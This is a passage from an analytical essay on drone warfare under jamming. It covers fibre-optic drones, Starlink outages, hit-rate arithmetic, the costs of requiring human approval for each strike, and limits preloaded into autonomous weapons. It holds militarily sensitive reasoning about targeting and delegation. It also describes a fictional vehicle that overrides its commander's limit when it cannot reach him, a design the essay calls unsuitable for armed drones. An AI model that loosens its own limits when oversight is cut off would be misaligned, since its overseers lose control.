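The comparison favors the new design because the older one kept trying to send 8 megabits per second over a degraded channel that could carry only 1, so its picture was bound to freeze. An ordinary video link that lowers its quality on a bad channel would have performed better than the older design. The drop to 8 percent occurred with the robot in full autonomy or a safe stop, and the study did not separate the effect of storing orders from the effect of letting the robot take over. Romaniak and Levus also caution that their simulation did not capture real radio conditions,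 in which losses tend to come in bursts.

In the 20-decibel case, video at 0.4 megabits per second would still be 3 decibels below the jamming. The method also affects what an operator can judge, because software that sends a sharp image of a truck and drops the background may also drop the people standing next to the truck. Storing orders on a weapon carries a similar risk. If an approval waits in memory for several seconds, the scene may have changed, so the weapon would have to discard the approval.

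### Fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic cable can carry clear live video to the pilot and his commands to the drone until the moment of impact. The drone lets out the fibre, which is thinner than fishing line, from a spool on board, so it doesn't have to drag the cable behind it. The enemy has no radio signal to locate. The pilot still has video when the drone is near the ground, so he can steer it away from the target in the last second.

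Russia first used fiber-optic drones at scale in August 2024, after Ukrainian troops crossed into its Kursk region and came to depend on a single supply road, according to Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*. Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles than Russia in Kursk and withdrew in March 2025. The drones clearly contributed, but depending on one supply road would have put the Ukrainian troops in trouble anyway.

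Most Ukrainian units flew fibre-optic drones 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). Both armies also had models that could reach about 40 kilometres. In November 2025, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, reported Russian drones that could reach up to 50 kilometres (UNITED24 Media, *Russia Fields Jam-Resistant 50km Fiber-Optic Drones*). A Chinese company now offers 100-kilometre reels of fibre in Russia, according to Safronov's *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (2026), but this does not prove that a drone can carry such a reel to a target.

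A spool of cable weighs more than a kilogram, which changes the drone's balance and leaves less weight for explosives or batteries. In September 2025, the Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialist Serhii Beskrestnov noted that a cable would reduce the range and warhead size of Russia's Molniya drone, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. By November 2026, he was reporting that Russia was nonetheless using cable-guided Molniyas on several parts of the front, flying at about 50 metres and reaching up to 30 kilometres, according to Slovo i Dilo.

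The fibre can also break. Illia Filimonov, who heads research and development at the Ukrainian drone maker 3DTech, told RBC-Ukraine that sharp turns, crossing flight paths, passing vehicles and weather can damage it. A kink or uneven winding during manufacturing can also ruin a spool. One Ukrainian commander told Ukrainska Pravda that a vehicle had made three or four trips under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective. Robert Tollast writes in RUSI's *In northern Ukraine, it was boy vs. Russian drone. The boy won* that units often send two or three drones on a mission, partly as backup.

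Reliable hit rates are hard to find. *A revolution in drone warfare* (Roche, 2026) reports a claim by Viktor Zubenko, head of the drone company Technohawk, that Ukrainian drones hit their targets 80 percent of the time and Russian drones 25 percent of the time. An 80 percent hit rate would be nearly double the 43 percent that Jajcay's team achieved with radio-controlled drones, but Zubenko is a manufacturer describing his own country's drones, so his figures may be biased.

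The price of fibre rose sharply in 2026 because data centres were buying it too. UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports a rise from about $4 to nearly $30 per kilometre. The fibre for one 30-kilometre drone can therefore cost nearly $1,000. 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* reports a much smaller rise for Chinese fibre, from $2.33 in 2025 to $5.83 in 2026. The two reports may cover different grades of fibre or different months.

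At the higher prices, a satellite terminal is cheaper than fibre. Oleksiy Babenko, who runs a drone company, calculated that 35 kilometres of fibre cost about $700 (30,000 hryvnias), while a Starlink terminal cost 18,000 hryvnias. He added that with Starlink a pilot could fly the drone from a café in Kyiv, according to Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones*.

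The cable leaves a trail from the launch point towards the target, which an enemy could in principle follow back to the crew, though following one strand may be difficult where there are thousands. The commander of Ukraine's National Guard published a video of trees and fields draped in fibre along Russian drone routes, and Ukrinform's *NG chief Pivnenko on enemy fiber-optic drones* reports that he compared it to a spider's web.

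A cable also keeps the operator close to the front, unless a separate link connects the operator to the launch station. 3DTech is preparing a combat test in which the operator controls the station through Starlink. The operator could then be far away, but would again rely on a satellite.

Use of fibre has grown quickly, though the available figures count different things. In January 2026, fibre-optic drones made up no more than 15 percent of all drones along the line of contact, according to an officer who spoke to Ukrainska Pravda. Ukraine's procurement agency supplied 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025, and its 2026 deliveries had passed 92 percent of that total by April, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). The monthly rate had nearly tripled from the previous year. The 70 percent share that Vivdych reported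 in September covers only the National Guard.

Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces once said that 15 to 20 percent of Russia's first-person-view attack drones used fibre-optic cable, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise*. Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone operator in the Kharkiv region, who said in May 2026 that Russian forces were using fibre for 90 percent of their attacks in the combat area. His figure applies only to that region, and there is no comparable figure for the whole front.

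For attacks within a few dozen kilometres, an army that can get enough cable can have both live human control and resistance to jamming. Cable is much less useful for an aircraft hunting mobile targets hundreds of kilometres away, the kind of mission DARPA intended CODE for.

### When approval takes seconds

Even with a perfect link, the operator may not exercise any judgement. 3DTech's Hydra station connects one console to up to five fibre-optic drones and displays five separate video streams. A crew can divide the drones among three consoles or leave all five to one person. If targeting software were added and the operator had three seconds to accept each target, he could check little more than whether the shape on the screen looked like a truck. He would not have time to ask another unit who was driving it or wait to see who got out.

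If the operator has no realistic chance to understand the target or refuse the attack, human approval is a formality, even though it would still appear in the records. In that case, an army that insists on a working link risks its crews and loses missions for the sake of a formality. The formality could even do harm if commanders accept less reliable software because they believe somebody is checking it.

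Supporters of human control can reply that even a hurried veto prevents some mistakes. If software proposes 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong, and a tired operator catches only 10 of the 50, the supervision is poor but still prevents 10 wrongful attacks. The operator may also have information that the software lacks, such as a radio message two minutes earlier that friendly troops had moved into a row of trees. If the software keeps making the same mistake, a person with a working link can stop the remaining attacks.

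The value of a veto depends heavily on what happens when the operator does nothing. A distracted operator may miss a genuine target if the weapon needs approval to attack, but lets it attack a mistaken one if it proceeds unless someone objects. An army could measure how much its operators contribute by mixing known false targets into exercises run at the pace expected in combat and counting how many the operators reject. It would also have to count the genuine targets they reject, since an operator who rejected everything would score perfectly on the false ones.

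## What does a force lose if it insists on human approval?

If a person must approve every attack, a weapon that loses contact before the approval arrives cannot attack. The force may lose a few minutes, a drone or the whole mission, depending on what the weapon does without a link.

### Return, circle, land or abort

A drone that turns for home when jammed will often fly back out of the jamming, so its pilot can regain control and try again. The force keeps the drone, but the extra flying drains the battery, and an enemy may follow the drone to its crew. The drone also needs a way to navigate home. Jajcay's team flew drones with no compass, satellite navigation or inertial sensors, so they could not have found their way back.

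Circling suits short interruptions, such as when Ukrainian drones lost Starshield for 10 to 20 seconds. The drone is still near the target when contact resumes, though circling burns fuel and makes it easier for air defences to hit. If it circles inside the jammed area, it may never regain contact. Landing saves the battery, but reception is usually worst at ground level, and the enemy may capture an intact drone with a live warhead if it lands on their side of the front. A force can prevent that by programming the weapon to abort, for example by diving into empty ground or blowing itself up, but it then loses both the weapon and the attack.

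Matthew Corbett, a US Army lieutenant colonel, describes a more useful fallback in an article for the Modern War Institute. In his fictional example, jamming cuts a unit's drones off from their operators. The drones then search areas that the unit listed before launch, compare what they see with a list of enemy equipment, and calculate the coordinates of any match. A drone with something to report flies back towards where it lost the link, then on towards its operator, until it can transmit. A person can then decide whether artillery should attack. Corbett wrote that no single military drone could yet do all of this.

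This fallback takes time, so it suits fixed targets, such as an ammunition store, better than moving ones. A drone that flies five kilometres back at 60 kilometres an hour delivers its report five minutes late, and a truck moving at 36 kilometres an hour will have gone three kilometres by then.

### Success per sortie

A simple formula gives the size of the loss:

success per sortie = q × h

Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of drones keep their link until a person decides whether to strike, and 60% of those hit. Out of 100 drones, 24 hit. With a perfect link 60 would hit, so the force needs 250 sorties to do what 100 would have done. At $500 a sortie, Jajcay's estimate of the materiel cost, each hit costs about $2,100 instead of $830.

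A force that insists on human approval usually makes fewer successful attacks. In the extreme case, q falls to zero and even the best pilots hit nothing. This happened to Jajcay's team, whose drones could not take off for hours at a time while Ukrainian jammers were running.

The value of q depends on when the pilot makes the final decision. A pilot who steers by hand keeps deciding until impact and needs the link for the whole flight. With terminal guidance, he needs it only until he has chosen the target, perhaps a kilometre or two before impact, where the jamming may be weaker. A person approves the attack in both cases, but the force loses fewer drones with terminal guidance.

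Jajcay's figures allow a rough estimate from real sorties. Enemy jamming, friendly jamming and interference from other drones ended at least 37 percent of them, so q was at most 0.63. Since 43 percent of all sorties hit, h was about 0.68. This means the team would have hit its target about 68 percent of the time without those failures, assuming the lost sorties would have gone like the rest. The estimate leaves out the missions the team declined, which made up between 30 and 53 percent of all requests if his two success rates are right. Weather and faulty drones account for some of those.

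A rule requiring human approval causes only part of such a shortfall. If software could choose and hit a proper target in a fraction m of the cases where the link failed, the rule would lower the success rate by (1 − q) × m. With illustrative values of 0.4 for q and 0.3 for m, the difference is 0.18, so delegation would raise success from 0.24 to 0.42. In Jajcay's unit, the losses came from cheap radios. Its drones carried no software that could choose a target, so m was zero and a rule would not have lowered his team's success rate.

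### Hit rates and drone losses

Qubit's Hungarian article *Autonóm fegyverek a jövő hadseregében* reports that Ukrainian first-person-view drones had a hit rate of 40 to 60 percent in good conditions in 2023, and that by mid-2024 the rate had fallen below 20 to 30 percent in heavily jammed sectors. It cites no source for either range.

Robert Brovdi gave a similar figure when he still commanded a single drone regiment. Ukrinform's *Efficiency of FPV drone use by AFU, Russian forces* quotes him as saying that 20 to 40 percent of drones on both sides reached and struck their targets, counting only recorded hits. The causes of failure included jamming, faulty electronics and soldiers shooting drones down. A Russian counter-drone unit was more pessimistic, claiming that 90 percent of Ukrainian attack drones failed around Bakhmut, according to EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’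 To Russian EW Attacks*. The unit was advertising its own work, and it blamed distance and terrain as well as jamming.

Jajcay served in one of the most contested sectors in 2024 and 2025, and his 43 percent hit rate is well above Qubit's figure for heavy jamming. Counting declined missions lowers his rate to 20 to 30 percent, which is much closer. Published hit rates may therefore differ partly because people count attempts differently. None of these sources follows the same crews from light to heavy jamming, so the size of the drop Qubit reports remains unproven, although there is little doubt that heavy jamming lowers hit rates.

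Qubit also repeats the best-known figure for losses, about 10,000 Ukrainian drones a month, and attributes most of them to jamming. The figure is more than three years old and comes from *Meatgrinder*, a May 2023 report by the London think tank RUSI. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses “at 10,000 a month”* quotes the report's passage on losses, which also estimates that Russia had at least one major jamming system for every 10 kilometres of front but does not separate losses to jamming from other losses.

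That August, Yuri Shchyhol, who headed Ukraine's state communications service, gave a much lower figure of 40 to 45 reconnaissance drones lost a day, or roughly 1,300 a month. Business Insider's *Russia and Ukraine are filling the sky with drones* (2023) could not establish whether RUSI had overstated the losses or Ukraine was playing them down. Shchyhol counted only reconnaissance drones, which may explain part of the gap.

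The figure of 10,000 is now small compared with production. Manufacturers built 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, or about 375,000 a month. Loss counts are also less informative when most drones fly only once, because a drone that destroys a tank counts as a loss too.

Hits are a better measure. Ukraine's defence minister reported 819,737 successful drone strikes in 2025, all confirmed by video, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans*. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* (2026) puts the 2026 total above 800,000 by June, about twice as many per month as in 2025. Units earn points for each confirmed strike and can exchange them for equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many as possible. The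 totals also include cable-guided drones and drones with terminal guidance, so they are weak evidence about ordinary radio links. Still, jamming did not paralyse Ukraine's drone forces, which officially need a person's decision for every strike.

### What stopped when Starlink failed

Satellite outages are another kind of evidence, because a whole force loses the same link at a known time. On 24 July 2025 a software failure in Starlink's core network disconnected tens of thousands of users around the world. Brovdi, who by then commanded all of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote at 10:41 p.m. that the service was down across the entire front. It came back between about 12:35 and 1:05 a.m., according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Starlink back online overnight* (2025). Brovdi said the outage lasted 150 minutes.

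Ukrainian crews kept flying combat missions during those two and a half hours, but without live video feeds, and they used attack drones for reconnaissance. Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications* (2025) reports that one drone commander had to postpone several operations. In the same article, Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded a system that collects video from thousands of drone crews, said that a force without the internet could do practically no fighting, but Brovdi's account does not support so strong a claim. Many crews presumably still had their own radio links to their drones and mainly lost the connection to headquarters. The outage was also a mild test because it came at night, when most first-person-view drones cannot fly, and Russian troops who relied on Starlink probably lost it too.

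When SpaceX disconnected Russia's Starlink terminals in February 2026, only Russian forces lost the service, and for much longer. The Insider reported that Russian troops could still talk by radio and field telephone, but many command posts lost their live video. Drones controlled through Starlink were affected most. The Rubicon drone unit stopped posting videos of strikes deep behind Ukrainian lines, and Molniya attack drones disappeared from supply routes in the Dnipropetrovsk region.

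Russia began to replace the service within days. OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026), from a Warsaw research centre, dates the cut-off to 5 February. By 9 February, according to a Ukrainian defence adviser, Russia was sending the front large numbers of terminals for its own satellites and relying more on mesh networks to navigate its drones. Soldiers complained that wind or snow could knock the new terminals' large dishes out of alignment, and that the connection was only good enough for sending messages.

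The Russians' loss of fighting power is harder to estimate. In The Star's *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026), a Ukrainian drone operator with the callsign Giovanni says they lost half their capacity for offence. The fall in combat engagements after 1 February is weak evidence of a collapse. Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 engagements that day and no more than 200 a day over the following week, but The Insider gives an average of about 180 a day for January and February, so 1 February was unusually violent and the following week was close to normal. The drop also began three days before OSW's date for the cut-off, though speed limits on the terminals were already in force.

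Wilk and Żochowski (2026) note in *Ukrainian counterattacks in Zaporizhzhia Oblast. Day 1455 of the war* that Ukraine had also reinforced the sector where it then advanced, with two brigades by some accounts. OSW reported Russian gains in other sectors that same week, near Sloviansk and inside Kostiantynivka. The cut-off made Russian attacks slower and less well coordinated, but it did not stop them.

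A force comes closest to paralysis when its weapons can use only one communications link. The Ukrainian commander who halted almost all his operations for three days in October 2026 had drones that depended on Starshield. Sea drones have a similar weakness. Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI explained in Reuters' *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025) that their operators need the satellite antenna both to steer and to see what kind of vessel is ahead. Far out at sea, no crew is close enough to take over by radio.

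### How to lose less without delegating

A force can avoid many of these losses if a person chooses the target before launch, or from close enough not to need a long link. Mortars are the cheapest example, at less than $100 a shell. According to Jajcay, a good mortar crew can land rounds on a target in under five minutes, while his team's drones needed about 15 from request to impact. He could not remember his team striking anything beyond mortar range, and most of its sorties went against targets that another weapon had already hit. So in his sector, the army often lost little when a drone sortie failed. A failed sortie would matter more to an army that was short of shells or had targets out of mortar range.

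Aircraft and tank crews can also fire at what they see without asking anyone over a radio. But the enemy may kill them, which is much of the reason armies bought drones. RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* argues that over-reliance on drones is causing Ukraine's forces serious problems and that Western militaries should not copy it. The advice suits rich countries that already have plenty of aircraft and artillery.

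A commander can attack a fixed target, such as a bridge, refinery or depot, by choosing the coordinates before launch and sending a missile or long-range drone that needs no further orders. Jamming the control link then has no effect, though jamming satellite navigation may still throw the weapon off course. Hitting defended targets is still expensive. Ukraine has to send 100 to 150 drones at up to $80,000 each for about ten to get through Russian air defences, according to Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine’s deep strikes hit their targets* (2025). At the top price, that is $8 million to $12 million for damage that may be negligible. The method also fails against targets that move before the weapon arrives.

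Sending more weapons can also make up for a bad link, but only if each one succeeds or fails independently of the others. If each drone has a 0.6 chance of success, three drones give a better than 90 percent chance of at least one hit. If each has a 0.24 chance, the force needs nine drones to pass 90 percent. But if one jammer covers the target throughout the attack, it may bring down all nine. Spreading the attempts over a day would help, because jammers do not run all the time.

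A force can also move the person who decides closer to the drone. An operator 5 kilometres away instead of 10 delivers four times as much power to it, which cuts the jammer's advantage to a quarter. But even a crew with a perfect connection to its drone cannot attack if it needs permission from a headquarters it cannot reach. Armies deal with this through mission command, in which a commander explains beforehand what the operation should achieve and subordinates who lose contact make their own decisions to that end. This also delegates the decision, but to a lieutenant who can see the drone's picture and is answerable for the choice.

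Mission command takes practice. Tsirlis writes that Marine Corps doctrine can work with or without information systems, provided leaders trust one another and are used to confusion. He also thinks the Corps has drifted since 2003 towards a style of command that depends on networks. Officers who have spent years asking headquarters for approval may do badly when they can't reach it.

Moving a crew five kilometres closer to the front improves its signal but also makes the journey to its position more dangerous. Russian drones patrol Ukrainian supply roads, lay mines on them, and lie on the ground beside them until a vehicle comes close, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*.

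### Can the enemy hide behind its jammers?

Opponents of mandatory human approval can object that it protects the enemy wherever the enemy can jam communications. The averages above understate this problem because an enemy will concentrate its best jammers around headquarters, air-defence batteries and supply hubs. Suppose a force flies 80 sorties against ordinary targets, where q is 0.5, and 20 against well-protected ones, where q is zero. With h at 0.6, it scores 24 hits from 100 sorties, the same as in the first example, but every hit is on an ordinary target.

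The usual reply is that an army can find and attack jammers because they transmit. Forces News reports that Russia's Rubicon units already do this to Ukraine. Once direction finders have located a jammer, a person can approve an attack on it with artillery, a cable-guided drone or a missile that homes in on the jammer's signal, none of which needs a radio link. If Ukraine neutralises Russian radar or jammers, its drones can fly deeper into Russian territory, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*. A jammer that protects a headquarters may also ground that headquarters' own drones.

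Attacking jammers works best against large ones that stay on. Ukrainian infantry and vehicle crews carry small jammers and switch them on when they hear a drone, according to Jajcay, and Russian troops can do the same. A jammer that transmits for a minute and then moves is hard to hit, and an army could spend more on hunting such devices than the enemy spends on replacing them. The Council on Foreign Relations article calls other ways of guiding a drone to its target, including more reliance on AI, "vital" where jamming persists. Terminal guidance would be enough where the operator can choose the target before the link fails.

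Jamming can't protect a bridge, since a commander can aim at it before launch, or a trench within mortar range. A vehicle that keeps moving 60 kilometres behind the front with its own jammer is much safer. Mortars and fibre-optic drones can't reach it, and its coordinates are soon out of date. A satellite-controlled drone might still catch it if the provider keeps the service running. Mobile missile launchers and air-defence batteries fit this description, and they are among the targets an army most wants to destroy.

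## What exactly is handed over when a weapon acts without its link?

An air-defence battery that keeps moving and is protected by its own jammers is hard to hit with a weapon that needs a person's approval. The Harpy, a drone sold by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), attacks such batteries without that approval. According to IAI, a crew can launch it without knowing where the target is. The drone searches for radar signals, picks a radar and dives into it. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a sales brochure, calls it "fully autonomous". The Bumblebee at Borysivka also flew its last stretch without a link, but its crew had already chosen the building.

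### Four steps of delegation

How much an army delegates to a weapon depends on which judgements people made before the link failed, and on how old those judgements are when the weapon strikes.

| What the weapon does by itself | Example | What people have decided | When they decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes an attack | Bumblebee, a Ukrainian quadcopter | To hit this building | Seconds before impact |
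| Finds a chosen target again | LRASM, an American anti-ship missile | To sink this ship | Before launch, perhaps half an hour earlier |
| Searches an area for a type of target | Harpy | To attack radars in this area | Before launch, up to nine hours earlier |
| Chooses among types of target | Mini Harpy, searching automatically | Which types to attack, and which matter most | Before launch, partly while writing the software |

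With terminal guidance, people give up little more than the chance to change their minds. Michael Carey writes in a Lieber Institute post that human involvement in such an attack often ends hundreds of metres before impact. A drone flying at 72 kilometres an hour covers 400 metres in 20 seconds. Somebody could walk out of a targeted building in that time, and the crew could neither see it nor turn the drone away.

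LRASM also recognises the target itself. A crew assigns it a particular ship, and if the missile loses its data link and satellite navigation, it can look for that ship with its own sensors. A ship sailing at 30 knots travels about 28 kilometres in half an hour, so it could be anywhere in a circle of some 2,400 square kilometres, which may also contain tankers and fishing boats. People have still decided which ship to sink, but software identifies that ship among the vessels it detects.

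People who use a Harpy decide that radars in a certain area are worth attacking, and its software applies that decision to whatever radar it finds. Palladyne AI's sales page, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, gives missions of up to nine hours, so the decision may be hours old at impact. Radars suit this delegation better than trucks do, because few civilian objects emit signals like those of an air-defence radar. But the signal doesn't show who is nearby, so whoever launches the weapon has to judge the risk to those people without knowing which radar it will hit.

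A radar crew can try to escape a Harpy by switching off its radar. But the smaller Mini Harpy has a camera as well as a radar seeker, and IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises automatic attacks on fixed and moving targets "of all types". That is a sales claim, but any weapon able to attack either a radar or a silent missile launcher needs a rule for choosing between them when it finds both. People have to decide in advance which target is worth more and what level of confidence the software must reach in identifying each. Programmers or planning staff may make some of these choices long before the commander who launches the weapon first sees it.

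A crew can hand over different decisions to the same model of weapon. It might pick each target itself in the morning, then send another weapon of that model to search for targets on its own in the afternoon. Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* quotes the company as saying that operators keep control "up to the last moment" and can stop an attack at any stage, but they can do so only while they have a link.

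### Limits set before launch

Once a weapon loses its link, people can control it only through what they loaded beforehand. Engagement limits restrict its attacks to certain places, times, types of target and conditions, and the software must check every limit before each attack.

The size of the search area can matter as much as the quality of the software. Suppose a weapon searches 100 square kilometres containing four enemy launchers and 300 civilian lorries. Its software recognises 80 percent of launchers and mistakes 1 percent of lorries for launchers. On average, it will match 3.2 launchers and 3 lorries, so nearly half its matches will be wrong. If scouts narrow the search to 5 square kilometres containing one launcher and 15 lorries, it will match an average of 0.8 launchers and 0.15 lorries, and about one match in six will be wrong. That error rate is still bad, but narrowing the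 search lowered it without any change to the software.

The 1 percent error rate would hold only in conditions like those of the tests. Jules Hurst, writing in Modern War Institute's *The Autonomy Papers* (2025), describes a Google algorithm that easily identified vehicles on the road but made startling errors when they were flipped over, as many are on battlefields.

Navies have long set limits in advance. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, traces the use of autonomous functions in American air defence to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to fear of atomic bombers. TWZ's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat* dates the Aegis system to nearly four decades ago. Its crew can choose how much it does by itself. In the most restrictive modes, a sailor fires or approves every missile. In the automatic modes, the system fires at anything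 that fits criteria the captain has set, such as speed, height and direction of approach, unless a sailor stops it. The captain can mix the two, for example by allowing automatic fire at fast objects just above the sea while requiring approval for anything that might be an airliner.

A ship's captain who sees an airliner approaching can change the weapon's mode at once because he is aboard, but a drone crew that has lost contact can't. Carey adds that a ship moves slowly, mostly defends itself and has many people to watch over each system, while the right settings for a group of attack drones may change from one block to the next.

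*Autonomy and the Future Force* (Massie, 2016) gives the land example of a Patriot missile battery that fires automatically into an area its owners have cleared. Massie, a British air force officer, argues that people can trust a machine more when its surroundings are predictable. He also compares autonomy to ordinary military delegation, in which a subordinate who nears the edge of his authority reports back and asks for guidance. A jammed drone can't ask, so its limits have to cover the cases in which a subordinate would have asked.

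### Orders written for a machine

Commanders can prepare for those cases in a simulator. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive" that a commander would sign before a weapon goes where nobody can intervene. It would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the conditions it needs, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and what records the weapon must keep. Lawyers, engineers and experienced officers would help to write it. In simulation, they would slow down fast encounters so that the commander could examine each decision, and speed up slow ones, such as a long underwater patrol, to help the commander stay focused.

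Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, takes the idea from medicine. Since the 1970s, patients have used advance care directives to refuse unwanted treatment in case they later cannot speak for themselves. She acknowledges a lot of evidence that these directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and no conversation can cover every turn an illness might take. She replies that an army can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that the machine will not depart from what was agreed. That addresses disobedience, but a weapon could still follow its directive perfectly in a situation its commander never imagined, and nobody would be watching over it, as a doctor does a patient, to notice the problem.

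Matthew Corbett, whose Modern War Institute article described jammed drones flying back to report what they had found, proposes giving machines a version of commander's intent. In the US Army, this is a statement of the result a commander wants and the key tasks needed to achieve it. Corbett thinks the key tasks are the easiest part to translate for a machine because they are specific, such as searching certain areas in a set order for items on a list. The purpose behind them is harder. A lieutenant ordered to clear a road for an aid convoy will probably realise that he should not destroy the road's only bridge, but a drone with "enemy vehicles on the road" on its list may attack a vehicle that is on the bridge.

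*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional ground vehicle that can act on the purpose behind its orders. The vehicle is taking a wounded soldier to hospital, and its commander has told it to ask before any detour that adds more than 5 percent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent. When its message fails to get through, the vehicle takes the detour anyway, because the commander's main aim was to save the soldier's life. The commander approves the change partway through.

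That design is sensible for an ambulance, but on an armed drone it would loosen the limits whenever the drone could not reach anybody, which is when people have least control over it. An army that loads commander's intent into a weapon therefore needs to keep that intent separate from the engagement limits, so that no interpretation of the mission's purpose can override them. Carey points out that engineers already build such limits into life-saving military drones, and that these limits hold whatever instructions the drones receive.

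### One flight across a map

Carey proposes limiting a weapon's autonomy according to both its type and its location. Each type of weapon would have certified ratings for the tasks it can perform by itself. Commanders would divide the operating area into cells, classify the risk in each, and set the maximum autonomy allowed there and how long it could last. The weapon would carry this map and change its own settings when it crossed a boundary or a time limit expired.

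Suppose a drone launches at 2:00 p.m., flies one kilometre a minute and loses its link after two minutes. Between kilometres 3 and 5 it crosses an inhabited village, where the map requires a person's approval for any attack. It can't get approval, so it flies on even if its camera picks out an enemy vehicle between the houses. The same rule applies between kilometres 7 and 8, over a friendly platoon. At kilometre 10 it enters a cell of enemy ground that officers believe is empty of civilians and have opened from 2:05 to 2:30. The drone is rated to recognise tanks in open country, so it may attack one here without asking. At 2:30 it switches to its most restrictive mode, whether or not it has found a tank.

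A single setting for the whole flight would work badly. One strict enough for the village would stop the jammed drone from attacking anything, and one loose enough for the empty ground would let it attack among the houses. Armies already vary the rules by area, using no-fire areas and "kill boxes", blocks of territory that commanders open to attack for a set period. The map would also leave a record, so if the drone killed farmers in the open cell, investigators could find out who had classified the cell, on what information, and whether the drone's rating was justified.

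Navigation errors shrink the area where the drone may act. If its error without satellites grows by 2 percent of the distance flown, it may be 200 metres off after 10 kilometres. In a cell two kilometres square, it would have to stay 200 metres inside every edge, which leaves 64 percent of the cell. After 30 kilometres the error is 600 metres and only 16 percent is left. After 50 kilometres nothing is left. Carey would not certify a drone to act alone where its error exceeds what the cell can tolerate. The rule is safe, but unless the drone can correct its position from landmarks, it gives the drone the least freedom deep in enemy territory, where an army most wants it to act alone.

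The drone's map may also be out of date. If the platoon advances into the open cell at 2:12, headquarters can close the cell on its own map but can't send the change to the drone. To let the drone act without its link, the army would have to keep its soldiers out of the cell until 2:30.

Nobody can give civilians that order. A person walking at 5 kilometres an hour reaches the middle of the cell from its edge in 12 minutes, and a car at 36 kilometres an hour does so in 100 seconds. The drone needs 10 minutes to get there. A time window long enough to be useful therefore can't guarantee that the cell is still empty, so other limits have to protect anyone who enters. A rule allowing attacks only on tanks should spare the car if the software recognises it correctly, but it doesn't protect someone walking past a tank.

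Carey admits that keeping the map right as the battle moves is "the real work". He cites a Ukrainian commander's estimate that drones make movement close to suicidal within about 25 kilometres of the front on each side. Along 100 kilometres of front, the enemy's side of this zone alone would contain 2,500 cells of one square kilometre. If officers renewed each cell every half hour, they would make 5,000 decisions an hour, so each of 50 officers would have 36 seconds per decision.

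He expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells, and would welcome maps that software drafts and people approve. At 36 seconds a cell, though, those officers would be signing off on a machine's judgement, much as he accuses drone operators of doing. Larger cells and longer windows would give them more time, but would mix houses with empty fields and give civilians more time to move between cells. An army could instead keep most cells closed and study a few carefully. That might work for hunting a missile launcher in a known valley, but not for defending a whole front.

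### Losing permission quickly, regaining it slowly

Conditions can also change inside a cell. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, describes a weapon that loses its link and satellite navigation while smoke or decoys confuse its sensors. Its software rightly stops it from attacking. Then the link briefly returns, or the weapon gets a clear view of a target for a few seconds. In his 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli argues that the weapon should lose permission to attack as soon as a necessary condition fails, and regain it only after gathering enough evidence that conditions are sound again. That evidence could be readings that stay good for long enough, confirmation from an independent sensor, or a new instruction from an operator.

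Engineers call this kind of lag hysteresis. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 does not keep switching at 20. On a weapon, rapid switching would give the enemy some control over when the weapon can fire. If a jammer transmits for seven seconds in every ten and permission returns as soon as the interference stops, the weapon is allowed to attack during the other three. If permission requires 20 unbroken seconds of good evidence, the weapon does not regain it while this jamming continues.

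A brief return of the link shows only that a radio signal is getting through. It doesn't show that the drone has its position right, that it is still tracking the same vehicle, or that anybody has looked at the target. The enemy may have left the gap in the jamming on purpose. If an operator uses those few seconds to check a picture and approve an attack, that is a new human decision and could justify restoring permission for that target. Oktenli would tie each permission to the evidence behind it, and the permission would lapse if the target track, the navigation data or the software changed before the weapon fired.

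An enemy who knows this rule could jam continuously to protect an area. Oktenli replies that leaving a weapon's permissions unchanged would let the weapon attack on worse evidence without defeating the jamming. A weapon should lose only the permissions that depended on what has failed, so it might still navigate, follow a target, relay data or go home. It might also keep permission to attack some types of target if several onboard sensors agreed. A Harpy that loses satellite navigation may be unable to determine whether it is still inside its permitted area, but it never needed a link to recognise a radar.

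An enemy can also exploit slow recovery. With a 20-second rule, a one-second burst of jamming every 20 seconds could stop the weapon from attacking. That jammer would transmit only 5 percent of the time and be hard to locate. A longer waiting period makes mistaken attacks less likely but lets the enemy jam less often. Oktenli would not set one figure for all weapons, because a short-range defence facing a mass attack needs a different rule from a drone flying near civilians.

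### Nuclear orders given in advance

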